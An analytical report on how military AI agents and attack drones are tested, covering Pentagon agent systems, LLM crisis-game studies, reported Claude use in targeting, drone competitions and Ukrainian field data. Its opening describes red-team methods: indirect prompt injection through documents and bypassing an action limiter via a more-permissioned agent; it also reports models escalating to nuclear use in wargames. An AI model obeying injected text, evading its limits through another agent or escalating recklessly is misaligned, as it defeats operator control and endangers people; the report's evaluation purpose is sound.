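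A separate program should enforce the limits on the agent's actions. Evaluators should count each action the program blocks as an agent failure, as they would with the drone's boundary monitor. Testers should also try to get around the program, for instance by asking another agent with wider permissions to send the order.

Testers should plant false information too. They can invent a ship, forge an allied report, or hide an instruction in a document that the agent will read. Hiding an instruction this way is called indirect prompt injection, and it works because a language model may treat text it retrieves as a command. Kane and Chaudhry cite the 2025 HalluLens benchmark, in which leading models invented answers about non-existent things up to 94 per cent of the time. Newer models may do much better, but a test that asks about a non-existent ship is still easy to run.

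After the agent accepts a false report, testers should correct the report and check whether the error remains in the map, the saved memory or the route planner's work. If the agent accepts none of 40 planted false reports, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it would accept fewer than about 7 per cent of similar ones. This estimate does not cover other kinds of false report, which an opponent may find.

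The navy can then release the agent in stages. At first it runs alongside the staff without influencing them. Next, one headquarters uses it for advice, and later it may take reversible actions such as requesting a report. The navy could also keep a copy of the agent with the memory it had when tested, and feed both versions some of the same live reports. If their outputs increasingly differ, the memory that the deployed agent has built up since testing is a likely cause, and the test results may no longer apply to it.

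### Experiments in planning and crisis games

Some of the best-known figures on AI in military planning are about speed. The 505th Command and Control Wing's *DAF Battle Network as lethal as ever says C3BM leader* describes a 2025 Air Force event in which teams designed software to help operators match weapons to targets. Breaking Defense reported that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds and people produced three in about 16 minutes, but that some of the software's options were not viable. If an officer needs two minutes to check an option, checking all ten takes 20 minutes. The software was not necessarily a language model.

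A more recent figure concerns Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme that uses AI agents for planning. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), independent testers found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work that was as good or better. The use of control groups strengthens the finding, but the summary omits the testers' names, the model and the number of teams, and it promotes an e-book by Scale AI, a company that sells such systems. "36 per cent faster" is also ambiguous. A ten-hour task would take 6.4 hours if the time fell by 36 per cent, or about 7.4 hours if the rate of work rose by 36 per cent.

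Researchers have published more detail about crisis games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight fictional countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive.

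In 2025, CSIS researchers tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios for the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the 2026 paper *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear leaders in 21 games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and none surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated in those with a deadline.

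These results do not predict what a model would recommend to a real staff, because the models may have treated the crises as fiction, the researchers chose the available actions, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. The differences between models and the effect of the deadline are more useful to testers. They are reasons to vary the wording and time pressure of each scenario, and to repeat the tests when a supplier changes the model.

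### Agent Network

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the system's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department says the system does not select or strike targets autonomously. It can still influence a commander's choice by leaving out an option, so testers should check whether known good options reach the commander.

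In the same announcement, the department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but names no test organisation and gives no dates, thresholds or results. Its 2024 manual on operational testing of AI excludes generative AI, so it does not provide the missing procedure. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed its July deadline for initial demonstrations across its priority AI projects, including Agent Network, and had not disclosed their status. The Pentagon has since renamed the office in charge, but existing programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

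Lumbra, one of the two named suppliers, says its platform traces each claim to a source, benchmarks agents before deployment and monitors them afterwards (Wheatley, 2026, *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI*). Tracing would make it much easier to score the steps an agent took, though a claim with a source can still be false. Lumbra's benchmark scores do not appear to be public, and they would not replace an independent test with military users.

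The Pentagon's incentives favour speed. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered "AI deployment velocity metrics" for all priority projects, reported at least monthly, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The department's strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. A team could run and score 200 short missions in that time, but it could not observe two months of accumulated memory unless the simulation ran faster than real time. Kane and Chaudhry add that in May the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply such models to its most classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the models.

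Agents are also spreading well beyond this project. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), his testimony to Congress as the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley reported more than 60,000 agents on the department's general AI platform. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army task force has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made up of agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), an intelligence security official says that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. The Pentagon could reserve the most demanding tests for agents that can affect targets, troops or networks, and test an agent that looks up legislation much more lightly.

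Defense One also cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argues that some tasks require more computation than a language model can perform. His argument is a reason to let agents pass calculations to ordinary software, but a tester cannot use it to estimate how often a particular agent will fail at a particular task.

### Claude in Operation Epic Fury

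Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. Press accounts agree that the military used Claude in the campaign, hours after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used the model for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Soufan Center, in *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026), considered it likely that staff used Claude through Palantir's platforms.

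Two unnamed sources told The Washington Post that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a version of the Post's report, says that the military used the technology to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry cite the Post for a stronger claim, that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. The number of targets struck is not a measure of how many Claude suggested, since planners may have identified many of them before the war. In early March the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the model, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

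None of this shows how well Claude performed, and no results from tests of Claude within Maven before the operation appear to be public. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the question was no longer whether the technology works. But his testimony does not mention Claude, and it gives no error rate or comparison with a staff working without AI. A system that suggested many wrong targets could produce the same figures for speed and volume. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven grew from over 50,000 users in May to more than 100,000 in September. This growth shows that the military is adopting Maven, but does not measure its accuracy.

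On the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not show whether Maven or Claude had any part in choosing the target. To find out, investigators would need a record of what the software suggested, which sources it used and what the officers changed.

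Outsiders have tried to study the effects of Maven's earlier vision models in Somalia. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reports that civilian harm increased after the military introduced AI and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it. The increase alone does not show that AI caused the harm, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

The Pentagon could learn much more from its own records. If independent reviewers examined a random 300 of the 13,000 targets and found six wrong, they could estimate an error rate of 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent, or roughly 100 to 560 wrong targets in the whole campaign. To separate Claude's contribution from the rest of Maven and from the officers' decisions, the reviewers would also need the model version and the suggestions officers rejected.

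## Competitions, exercises and combat as tests

Armed forces also use competitions between manufacturers, exercises with serving units, and war to learn what AI and drones can do. The organisers of a competition can give every drone the same target and count the hits. Nobody can control conditions that way in a war, but the drones face real jamming and a real enemy.

### The Drone Dominance competitions

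The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme buys small attack drones that crash into a target and explode. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, told the Senate in February that the programme had $1.1 billion and planned to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. It would choose the manufacturers through four competitions, called Gauntlets. Each would be harder than the last, with fewer winners, larger orders and lower prices per drone.

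The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that troops received two hours of training, then had to find and hit a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away, first with one drone and then with several in the air at once. Next they searched for targets in an urban area. The manufacturers' own pilots could earn bonus points in an optional live-fire test.

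Evaluators recorded strike accuracy, set-up time and the time taken to find the target. The troops rated each drone's usability, and the final score also reflected the manufacturer's production capacity. Travis Metz, the head of the programme, said that answers to the question "Would you take this drone to battle?" correlated with every other measure (Zoldi, in *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*). The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a pilot who has just hit the target is likely to say yes.

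The second Gauntlet took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports its results, and *Gauntlet Phase II* (Inside Unmanned Systems) describes the missions the organisers had planned.

| | Gauntlet 1 | Gauntlet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 26 companies | 19 companies with 23 drone designs |
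| Sorties | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Long-range task | Strike up to 10 km away | Strike up to 20 km away (planned) |
| Urban task | Strikes within about 5 km | Strikes within 2 km, including indoors (planned) |
| Defences against drones | None | Jamming and other measures (planned) |
| Highest score | Skycutter | Perennial Autonomy at long range, Neros at close quarters |
| Drones to be bought | About 30,000 | About 60,000 |

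Public accounts of the first round differ on some details. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the round did not test night operations, while Zoldi's account includes urban missions at night. Zoldi reports roughly 60 operators, while Inside Unmanned Systems reports roughly 100 personnel, which may include people who did not fly.

### What a place on the leaderboard means

Skycutter won the first round with 99.3 points and Neros came second with 87.5. Six of the 11 winners scored between 70 and 72.9. Because the score combines flying, usability and production capacity, a commander cannot tell from it how often a drone hits its target. Some companies did well in the missions but missed the leaderboard. The programme described the ranking on its website as "a snapshot" of how the invited companies performed in particular missions, not a statement about the best drones in the industry, according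 to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

The samples were also small. If the companies shared the 800 sorties equally, each made about 31, or roughly eight in each of the four types of mission that Zoldi describes. A drone that succeeded on six of eight flights would have a success rate of 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 35 to 97 per cent. Metz acknowledged that the weather and differences between operators added noise. Wind or a better pilot could have changed the ranking of the six companies separated by less than three points. The ranking matters because companies with higher scores receive larger orders, as Terrill (2026) reports in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*. The organisers could reduce the noise by having each crew fly several designs in random order.

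Skycutter's drone trailed a fibre-optic cable about 20 kilometres long, which carried its video and commands. The first round included no deliberate jamming, but the pine trees at Fort Benning blocked radio signals, so the cable was still an advantage. It would probably help more against a jammer. However, the cable adds weight, can snag, and prevents the drone from circling back for a second attempt. Commanders might reasonably prefer different drones in open country and in forest, regardless of the ranking.

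To illustrate the progress between rounds, officials said that all 11 "platforms" evaluated at long distance in the second Gauntlet reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of "drones" in the first reached 10. If a platform means a design and a drone means a single aircraft, these figures measure different things. For example, if each of 11 designs made ten flights and reached 15 kilometres on three of them, all 11 designs would count as having reached that distance, although only 30 per cent of the flights did.

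The entrants had changed too. According to Eurasia Review's *U.S. Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, 49 companies brought 79 systems to a qualifying event in Michigan before the second round. The organisers had therefore already removed many of the weaker designs. The drones may well have improved a great deal in six months. The organisers could measure any improvement by flying a few of the first round's winners, unchanged, on the second course.

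The second round also gave AI a larger role. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, the programme told companies that automated target recognition, autonomous search and control of several drones by one operator could each give them an edge. Neros won the close-quarters ranking with a drone that can fly itself to a target the operator has selected. Terrill reports that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial. Perennial said afterwards that its systems had "proved their operational reliability under heavily contested conditions", but neither company's hit rate in the competition appears to be public.

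### Testing the factory as well as the drone

The programme also tests whether manufacturers can deliver. The first winners were supposed to deliver half their orders within two and a half months and the rest about two months later. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, reports that on 25 August, more than five months after the competition, the programme's public tracker showed deliveries of 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered, or 60 per cent. Only three of the 11 companies had delivered everything. Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from suppliers that American law allows.

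These figures are better evidence than most in this field, because anyone can compare a delivery with an order and a date. They don't measure whether the delivered drones work. The tracker listed every drone from three of the companies, including Skycutter, as "pending inspection", which could mean a problem with the parts or only slow paperwork.

A drone from the production line may also differ from the one that competed. A company that cannot get its usual motor may fit another, and the Pentagon intended to exclude Chinese motors and batteries from the second round onward. The Army could take 29 drones at random from each large delivery and repeat the long-range flight. If all 29 succeeded, it could be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of the batch could make that flight in those conditions. At the first round's maximum price of $5,000 per drone, losing all 29 would cost at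 most $145,000.

### Scarlet Dragon

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that commands several divisions, has used its Scarlet Dragon exercises to develop Maven Smart System since 2020. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers in the exercises practise finding possible targets, identifying them, removing those they may not lawfully attack, ranking the rest and assigning them to units that can fire. They start with simple simulations and finish with live fire at practice targets. Software developers work beside them and revise the system in cycles of about 90 days, so each exercise tests the changes made since the last one.

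This arrangement finds faults that a test on stored images would miss. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also learned to switch off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. This is valuable evidence about the human-machine team, but a count of how often operators switched off a working algorithm or kept using a failing one would make it stronger.

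The best-known result comes from Probasco, who writes that the corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS repeated the comparison in 2026 as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. But Probasco's paper does not define "performance" or give the number of targets, the time they took or the errors in either case. Probasco writes that the details of the system were not the paper's focus. The study was a collaboration with the corps under a formal agreement, and the corps supplied data and access. The researchers interviewed many participants and attended one development exercise.

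The 2003 cell served a real war over a wide area, while the corps was in an exercise whose organisers chose the targets. The staff counts may also cover different jobs. If the 2,000 included people who collected and analysed images, and the 20 relied on analysts and company engineers elsewhere, part of the saving in staff comes from a difference in who was counted.

In a fair comparison, one of two similar teams would use Maven and the other would not. Evaluators would count everyone who contributed, including the contractors, and record errors as well as speed. The team with Maven might still do far better, since Maven replaces a lot of manual copying between systems, but the army would know how much better and with how many errors.

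The claim about speed has a clearer source. In 2024 Brigadier General John Cogbill, then deputy commander of the corps, said that passing a target digitally took 743 minutes in the first exercise and less than one minute after several years of work, as Army Times reported. The first figure comes from a single target, an inflatable tank in the open, on the first attempt, which can be slow because nobody has connected the computers or practised the procedure. The later figure comes from different software and more experienced staff, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of AI. Both figures also measure only how fast the message travels, not whether the target is correct.

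Army leaders hope the system will let a unit make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people share the work and one person handles each decision, they have 72 seconds per decision. If checking a target properly takes three minutes, they can check only 400 an hour. Evaluators should therefore measure how accuracy changes as the pace rises.

Later claims about Maven's speed come mostly from one reporter, Katrina Manson. CSIS cites an unnamed official in her book, who said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson said the system went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 with language models. The two accounts probably rest on the same estimate. Manson also warned that people are losing the ability to cross-check the results.

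The exercises continue about three times a year. In December 2025 an artillery crew practised flying a rocket launcher into position and received target data through Maven, while radar crews tracked helicopters and small drones. A warrant officer who took part praised the freedom, saying "It's not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables" (Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*). That freedom helps people invent things but makes the results hard to judge, because people who haven't said beforehand what would count as failure can nearly always find something that went well. The corps could keep the open format and set aside one day of each exercise for a test with frozen software, written criteria and outside evaluators.

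### Replicator

In August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. To save time, the Pentagon largely chose systems that the services were already developing or buying, such as the Switchblade 600 attack drone. It could therefore draw on earlier tests of individual drones. It bought separate software to connect the drones and make them work together.

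By the deadline in August 2025, the programme had delivered hundreds of drones, according to press reports. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that some systems were unreliable and that others were too expensive or took too long to build. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different manufacturers. These accounts came from unnamed people, and no full set of test results appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which systems failed or how often.

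The software problems would be expected if most of the earlier evidence came from testing drones one at a time. Two drones that each find 90 per cent of targets alone may, in a group, chase the same vehicle, jam each other's radios or wait for a message that never arrives. Testers can find these failures only by trying the drones as a group, which requires enough drones, and the programme was still trying to buy them. Replicator's headline goal was to deliver a certain number of drones by a certain date, which doesn't measure whether the drones work together or how much the programme learns.

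### Brave1 and "Test in Ukraine"

Ukraine's state-backed group Brave1 connects arms developers with the military. In July 2025 it opened its "Test in Ukraine" scheme to foreign companies. They can run their own trials with access to front-line users or leave the testing to Brave1, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*. A company that leaves the testing to Brave1 sends its product, trains the Ukrainian users online and then waits for a report (Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025)).

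Many of these tests take place outside combat. The German manufacturer Diehl, the first foreign company to complete a trial, took a ground robot to a brigade's training ground. Soldiers who had used such robots in the war tried it and recommended changes. This kind of trial is closer to an operational test with unusually well-qualified users, and it is a safer way than combat to find a weak wheel or a confusing control. The Ukrainian government published no performance figures from the trial.

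By May 2026 hundreds of foreign companies had applied and dozens were testing, some of them on the battlefield, according to Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, in Business Insider's *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026). These numbers show high demand but don't measure how the products performed. Hrytseniuk said that participating lets companies describe their products as tested and, in some cases, combat-proven. Nobody has defined how many missions or hits a product needs to be called combat-proven, so the label could apply to a drone that failed nine times and succeeded once.

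The British startup Occam Industries is a better example of what such a trial can show. Its AI software worked in early tests, but the company soon learned that the European drones carrying it were poorly suited to the front. Brave1 introduced the company to Ukrainian manufacturers, and it moved the software to their drones. Those drones have different cameras, processors and flight behaviour, so the earlier results for the software apply only partly to the new combination.

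General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said companies that had tried their weapons in Ukraine "either learned a lot, or they've decided to go home" (*NATO Commander Urges More Arms Makers To Test Their Weapons in Ukraine*). Companies that go home seldom publicize it, so anyone who judges foreign drones by the companies still in Ukraine will overestimate the average one.

### Points for filmed strikes and data for training AI

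Ukraine also collects evidence through a reward scheme. Drone units upload videos of their strikes, officials check them, and the units receive points to spend on drones and other equipment in an online market run by Brave1. In 2025 the BBC reported that a unit could earn 20 points for damaging a tank and 40 for destroying one. The scheme gives the government a large, quickly updated record of what units hit and which equipment they buy. Because points are scarce, the purchases are evidence of which drones soldiers really prefer.

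The record is much less useful for calculating a success rate, because crews have a reason to upload hits but not misses. The point values also affect what crews attack. In late 2025 the Guardian reported that Ukraine had doubled the points for killing an infantryman from six to 12. If strikes on infantry rose the next month, an analyst could not tell from the total whether the drones had improved or crews were targeting infantry more often to earn the extra points.

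The war in Ukraine also supplies training data. In December 2024 Reuters reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. In 2026 Ukraine began to let allies use its battlefield data to train AI. Images of real vehicles under real camouflage are far better for developers than staged ones. But a jammed drone often loses its video just before it fails, so the archive may contain few examples of the conditions that matter most. Developers should also keep the latest weeks of footage out of training and test on them, because a model that does well on older footage may not recognise newly improvised armour.

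### Hit rates and what they count

Published hit rates for FPV drones vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported from fieldwork in Ukraine that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the crew's skill. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone team there, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, technical faults or jamming.

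Both of Jajcay's figures are correct, since the first counts launches and the second counts requests. A manufacturer could advertise the first and a critic quote the second, both truthfully.

The most important figure for AI is the effect of automatic terminal guidance. The operator selects a target and the software steers the drone for the last stretch, where hills and jammers often cut the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. She based this on research among people involved in the war, not on a controlled comparison of flights. The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. The midpoint of her higher range, 75 per cent, is five times the midpoint of her lower range, but less than double the 43 per cent of Jajcay's team.

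Terminal guidance is likely to bring a real improvement, because drones often miss when they lose the link in the last few hundred metres, and it addresses that problem directly. Metz said that many of the successful attacks in the first Gauntlet used some form of it. The public evidence is not enough to determine how much of the reported gain comes from the guidance and how much from the people who use it and the targets they choose.

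### How field figures go wrong

Missing footage alone can distort a result badly. Suppose 100 sorties produce 30 hits and 70 misses. A second drone films 27 of the hits but only ten of the misses, because it flies in good weather and away from the heaviest jamming. Someone who counts the videos will find 27 hits in 37 attempts, a hit rate of 73 per cent, when the true rate is 30 per cent.

The lack of a comparison group can be just as misleading, even if every flight is recorded. In this invented example, crews use terminal guidance mainly against easy targets because the software locks on to them more readily.

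| Target | Hits without guidance | Hits with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicle in the open | 20 of 40 (50%) | 108 of 180 (60%) |
| Moving vehicle near trees | 16 of 160 (10%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| All targets | 36 of 200 (18%) | 111 of 200 (56%) |

Overall, the hit rate with guidance is three times the rate without it, but most of this difference comes from the choice of targets. If the crews without guidance had attacked the same mix of targets as the others, they would have hit about 46 per cent of them, so guidance adds roughly ten percentage points here. Differences between crews can distort the result in the same way. A brigade may give its newest drones to its best pilots, whose skill may explain why the drones do well.

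Sellers' reports add another bias. A company sees the failures its customers report and chooses which successes to publish. Its engineers may also be on hand to help the crew during a trial, so the product performs better than it will a year later, when the crew has nobody to call. An army can require the complete log as a condition of the trial, including the flights the company would like to exclude.

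The enemy can also change its jammers and decoys within weeks. Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, Oleksii Vyskub, told Business Insider that Ukrainian drones often receive updates every three months before returning to combat. A three-month average would hide the enemy's changes, so evaluators should plot results by week and keep some crews on the old version while others try the new one. If both versions get worse in the same week, the enemy or the weather has probably changed, but if only the new one does, the update is the more likely cause.

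An army at war can often make a fair comparison without withholding equipment, because new guidance units arrive a few at a time and not every crew can have them at once. The army could choose who gets them first by lottery among crews in the same sector. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30 to 50 per cent, it would need about 90 independent flights with the guidance and 90 without. In practice it would need more, because flights by one crew on one day resemble each other. Ukraine has enough flights, since according to Metz it expected to make five or six million such drones in 2026, but it is much harder to get tired crews to report the flights that fail.

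### The ethics of testing in war

The main argument for testing in combat is that it includes conditions that a range leaves out. The opponent is really trying to defeat the drone, aviation authorities don't restrict jamming, and the operators are cold, frightened and short of batteries. Soldiers also discover needs that no engineer thought of, and a manufacturer that hears about them can change the design in days. For Ukraine, delay also means more deaths. A brigade that has run out of shells may sensibly take a drone that works half the time rather than wait for a more precise estimate of its reliability.

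This argument is strongest when the army that takes the risk also needs the weapon. It is weaker when a foreign company wants a combat record to help sell its product, because a failed mission may expose a Ukrainian crew to artillery for something their army never buys. Brave1 reduces that risk by starting trials on a training ground. An army could also accept a battlefield trial only if a unit has asked for the product and has a proven weapon ready in case it fails.

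Consent is harder to deal with. Volunteers in a medical trial can refuse to take part or withdraw, and an independent committee reviews the plan first. Soldiers can give an opinion about a new drone, but they serve under orders. Civilians near the target have no say and may not know that a test is taking place. The people running the trial cannot get these civilians' consent, so they have a stronger duty to limit the danger. They should not look for a fault in battle that they could have found on a range. They should begin far from civilians, with targets that an operator has identified, and leave autonomous search for later.

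A particular drone with good guidance may endanger civilians less than an unguided shell, as supporters may argue, but the field data are weakest on civilian harm. A crew that hits a tank has a video and a reward, while a crew whose drone locks on to a family's car may not know what it hit and has good reason not to upload the video. A high hit rate is therefore weak evidence of how often strikes are wrongful. To estimate that, investigators have to examine a random sample of all strikes, including those nobody has complained about.

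Lessons from one war may also not apply in the next. Grynkewich said that Ukraine's environment "is going to be the environment that we face", and he may be right about the density of drones and jamming. But small drones in Ukraine mostly fly short distances over farmland and villages, while a war in the Pacific would involve long flights over water, salt corrosion and ships as targets. The success rate of Maven's vision models was less than half as high in the Philippines as in Afghanistan. Faults are more likely than success rates to carry over from one war to another. A connector that breaks in a Ukrainian winter will probably break in a Norwegian one, but a navy can learn almost nothing about its own chances from a 70 per cent hit rate near Pokrovsk.

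### What to record

A unit in combat cannot run a laboratory, but it can keep the facts that evaluators will need:

- every mission that someone requested, including those the crew declined or abandoned, and why
- the exact drone, software version and settings
- the time, place, distance, weather and type of target
- any jamming, decoys or other enemy countermeasures
- the crew's experience, and whether they chose this drone or this target for it
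- what the software proposed and what the operator changed
- the outcome, who confirmed it and how
- harm or near misses involving civilians and friendly troops
- results in the same sector and week with the weapon that the unit would otherwise have used

The drone and its control station can log most technical items automatically, leaving the crew only a few questions to answer after each flight. The army should reward complete logs whatever the flight's result, or crews will fill them in mainly after successes. It should also protect the records, because a list of the conditions in which a drone fails would be useful to the enemy.

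The form needs a box for "unknown". Suppose a unit logs 100 sorties with 30 confirmed hits, 50 confirmed misses and 20 unknown outcomes. Dropping the unknowns gives a hit rate of 38 per cent (30 of 80), but the true rate for all 100 sorties could be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent. If the unknowns are recorded, evaluators can report that range and send an observer on later sorties to get a narrower one.

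## The government as customer, funder and judge

When a defence ministry asks its units for complete records of a new drone's flights, it is often evaluating a product that it has paid for and publicly praised. It may have funded the research and bought the drone, and may also have to judge whether the drone works. In three well-documented American cases, the government combined such roles in ways that helped a technology improve.

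### Integrated circuits for Minuteman and Apollo

In the early 1960s the integrated circuit, which puts several transistors on one silicon chip, was expensive and unproven, but designers of missiles and spacecraft wanted it because it was light. According to FedTech (2018), two decisions moved chips into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the Apollo guidance computer would use them, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile.

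The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the Apollo computer and bought the first chips. In 1962 it ordered 64 from Texas Instruments at $1,000 each, and one of its orders from Fairchild was for 200 at $29.10 each. According to EEJournal, Fairchild repeatedly delivered from stock within days, before Texas Instruments had shipped its hand-built chips. MIT ran about a dozen acceptance tests on the chips and returned a whole batch of 1,000 if one chip failed. By the zero-failure rule, if all 1,000 passed, MIT could be 95 per cent confident that the factory's failure rate on those tests was below about 0.3 per cent.

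The sales figures below come from a table in History of Computer Communications, and the average prices come from the economist John Tilton's 1971 study of the industry.

| Year | Total US sales | Government share | Average price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 |

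Dividing sales by price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Over those years, the government's spending rose from $4 million to $115 million, while other customers' spending rose from zero to $197 million.

Apollo's role as a chip buyer is easy to exaggerate. NASA says MIT had ordered some 60 per cent of the world's available chips by 1963. That may be true of the first months, but the Computer History Museum's *1962* puts the Apollo computer's total use at 200,000 chips, at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million. The government bought about $111 million worth of chips between 1962 and 1965, and by 1965 Minuteman was the largest single consumer.

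Prices would probably have fallen without either project, though more slowly. Fairchild's process was already far cheaper than its rival's when MIT placed its first orders. The government added a large early market and a strict test close to the intended use. Manufacturers lost money on a rejected batch and could expect another order if they fixed the fault.

### The DARPA Grand Challenges

To speed up work on driverless vehicles, DARPA offered a $1 million prize for one that could cross a course of about 142 miles in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen teams competed in March 2004, and none finished. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle went furthest, covering 7.4 miles before it got stuck.

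DARPA held the race again in October 2005, with a $2 million prize and a 132-mile course. Five of the 23 vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's vehicle won in just under seven hours. Twenty-two of the 23 went farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

Officials only had to measure distance and time, so the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of the technology. Teams received the exact route two hours before the start, so they could not rehearse it, and nobody could steer a vehicle during the race. Even when a vehicle failed, its team could see where it had stopped and had something to repair. DARPA was promoting driverless vehicles in general and had no reason to favour a particular entrant.

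The races were much better at showing that something was possible than at measuring reliability. Each vehicle made one run a year. Stanford's vehicle beat the runner-up by about 11 minutes, which is too small a margin to show that it would win again. The desert course had no ordinary traffic, but DARPA added moving cars in its 2007 Urban Challenge, which six of 11 finalists completed. None of the races had an opponent trying to make the vehicles fail.

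### Face recognition from FERET onwards

The Pentagon's Face Recognition Technology programme, FERET, began in 1993. It paid researchers to develop algorithms and collected more than 14,000 images of 1,199 people to test them on. Developers received some of the images, while the testers kept the rest hidden. NIST, the federal standards institute, ran the later tests.

The table gives the share of genuine matches that the best systems missed. In each case, testers set the system to accept one in 1,000 pairs of pictures that showed different people.

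| Year | Genuine matches missed |
|---|---|
| 1993 | 79% |
| 1997 | 54% |
| 2002 | 20% |
| 2006 | 1% |
| 2010 | 0.3% |

The tests had to hold the rate of false matches constant while measuring missed matches, because otherwise a developer could have missed fewer matches simply by accepting more false ones. Keeping the test images hidden made it harder to tune an algorithm to the test, and regular testing let everyone compare new algorithms with old ones.

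Part of the gain came from better cameras rather than better algorithms, because the 2006 result used very high-resolution photographs and three-dimensional scans. An average can also hide large differences between demographic groups. In 2019 NIST reported that many algorithms falsely matched people in some groups 10 to 100 times as often as in others.

### When companies lead

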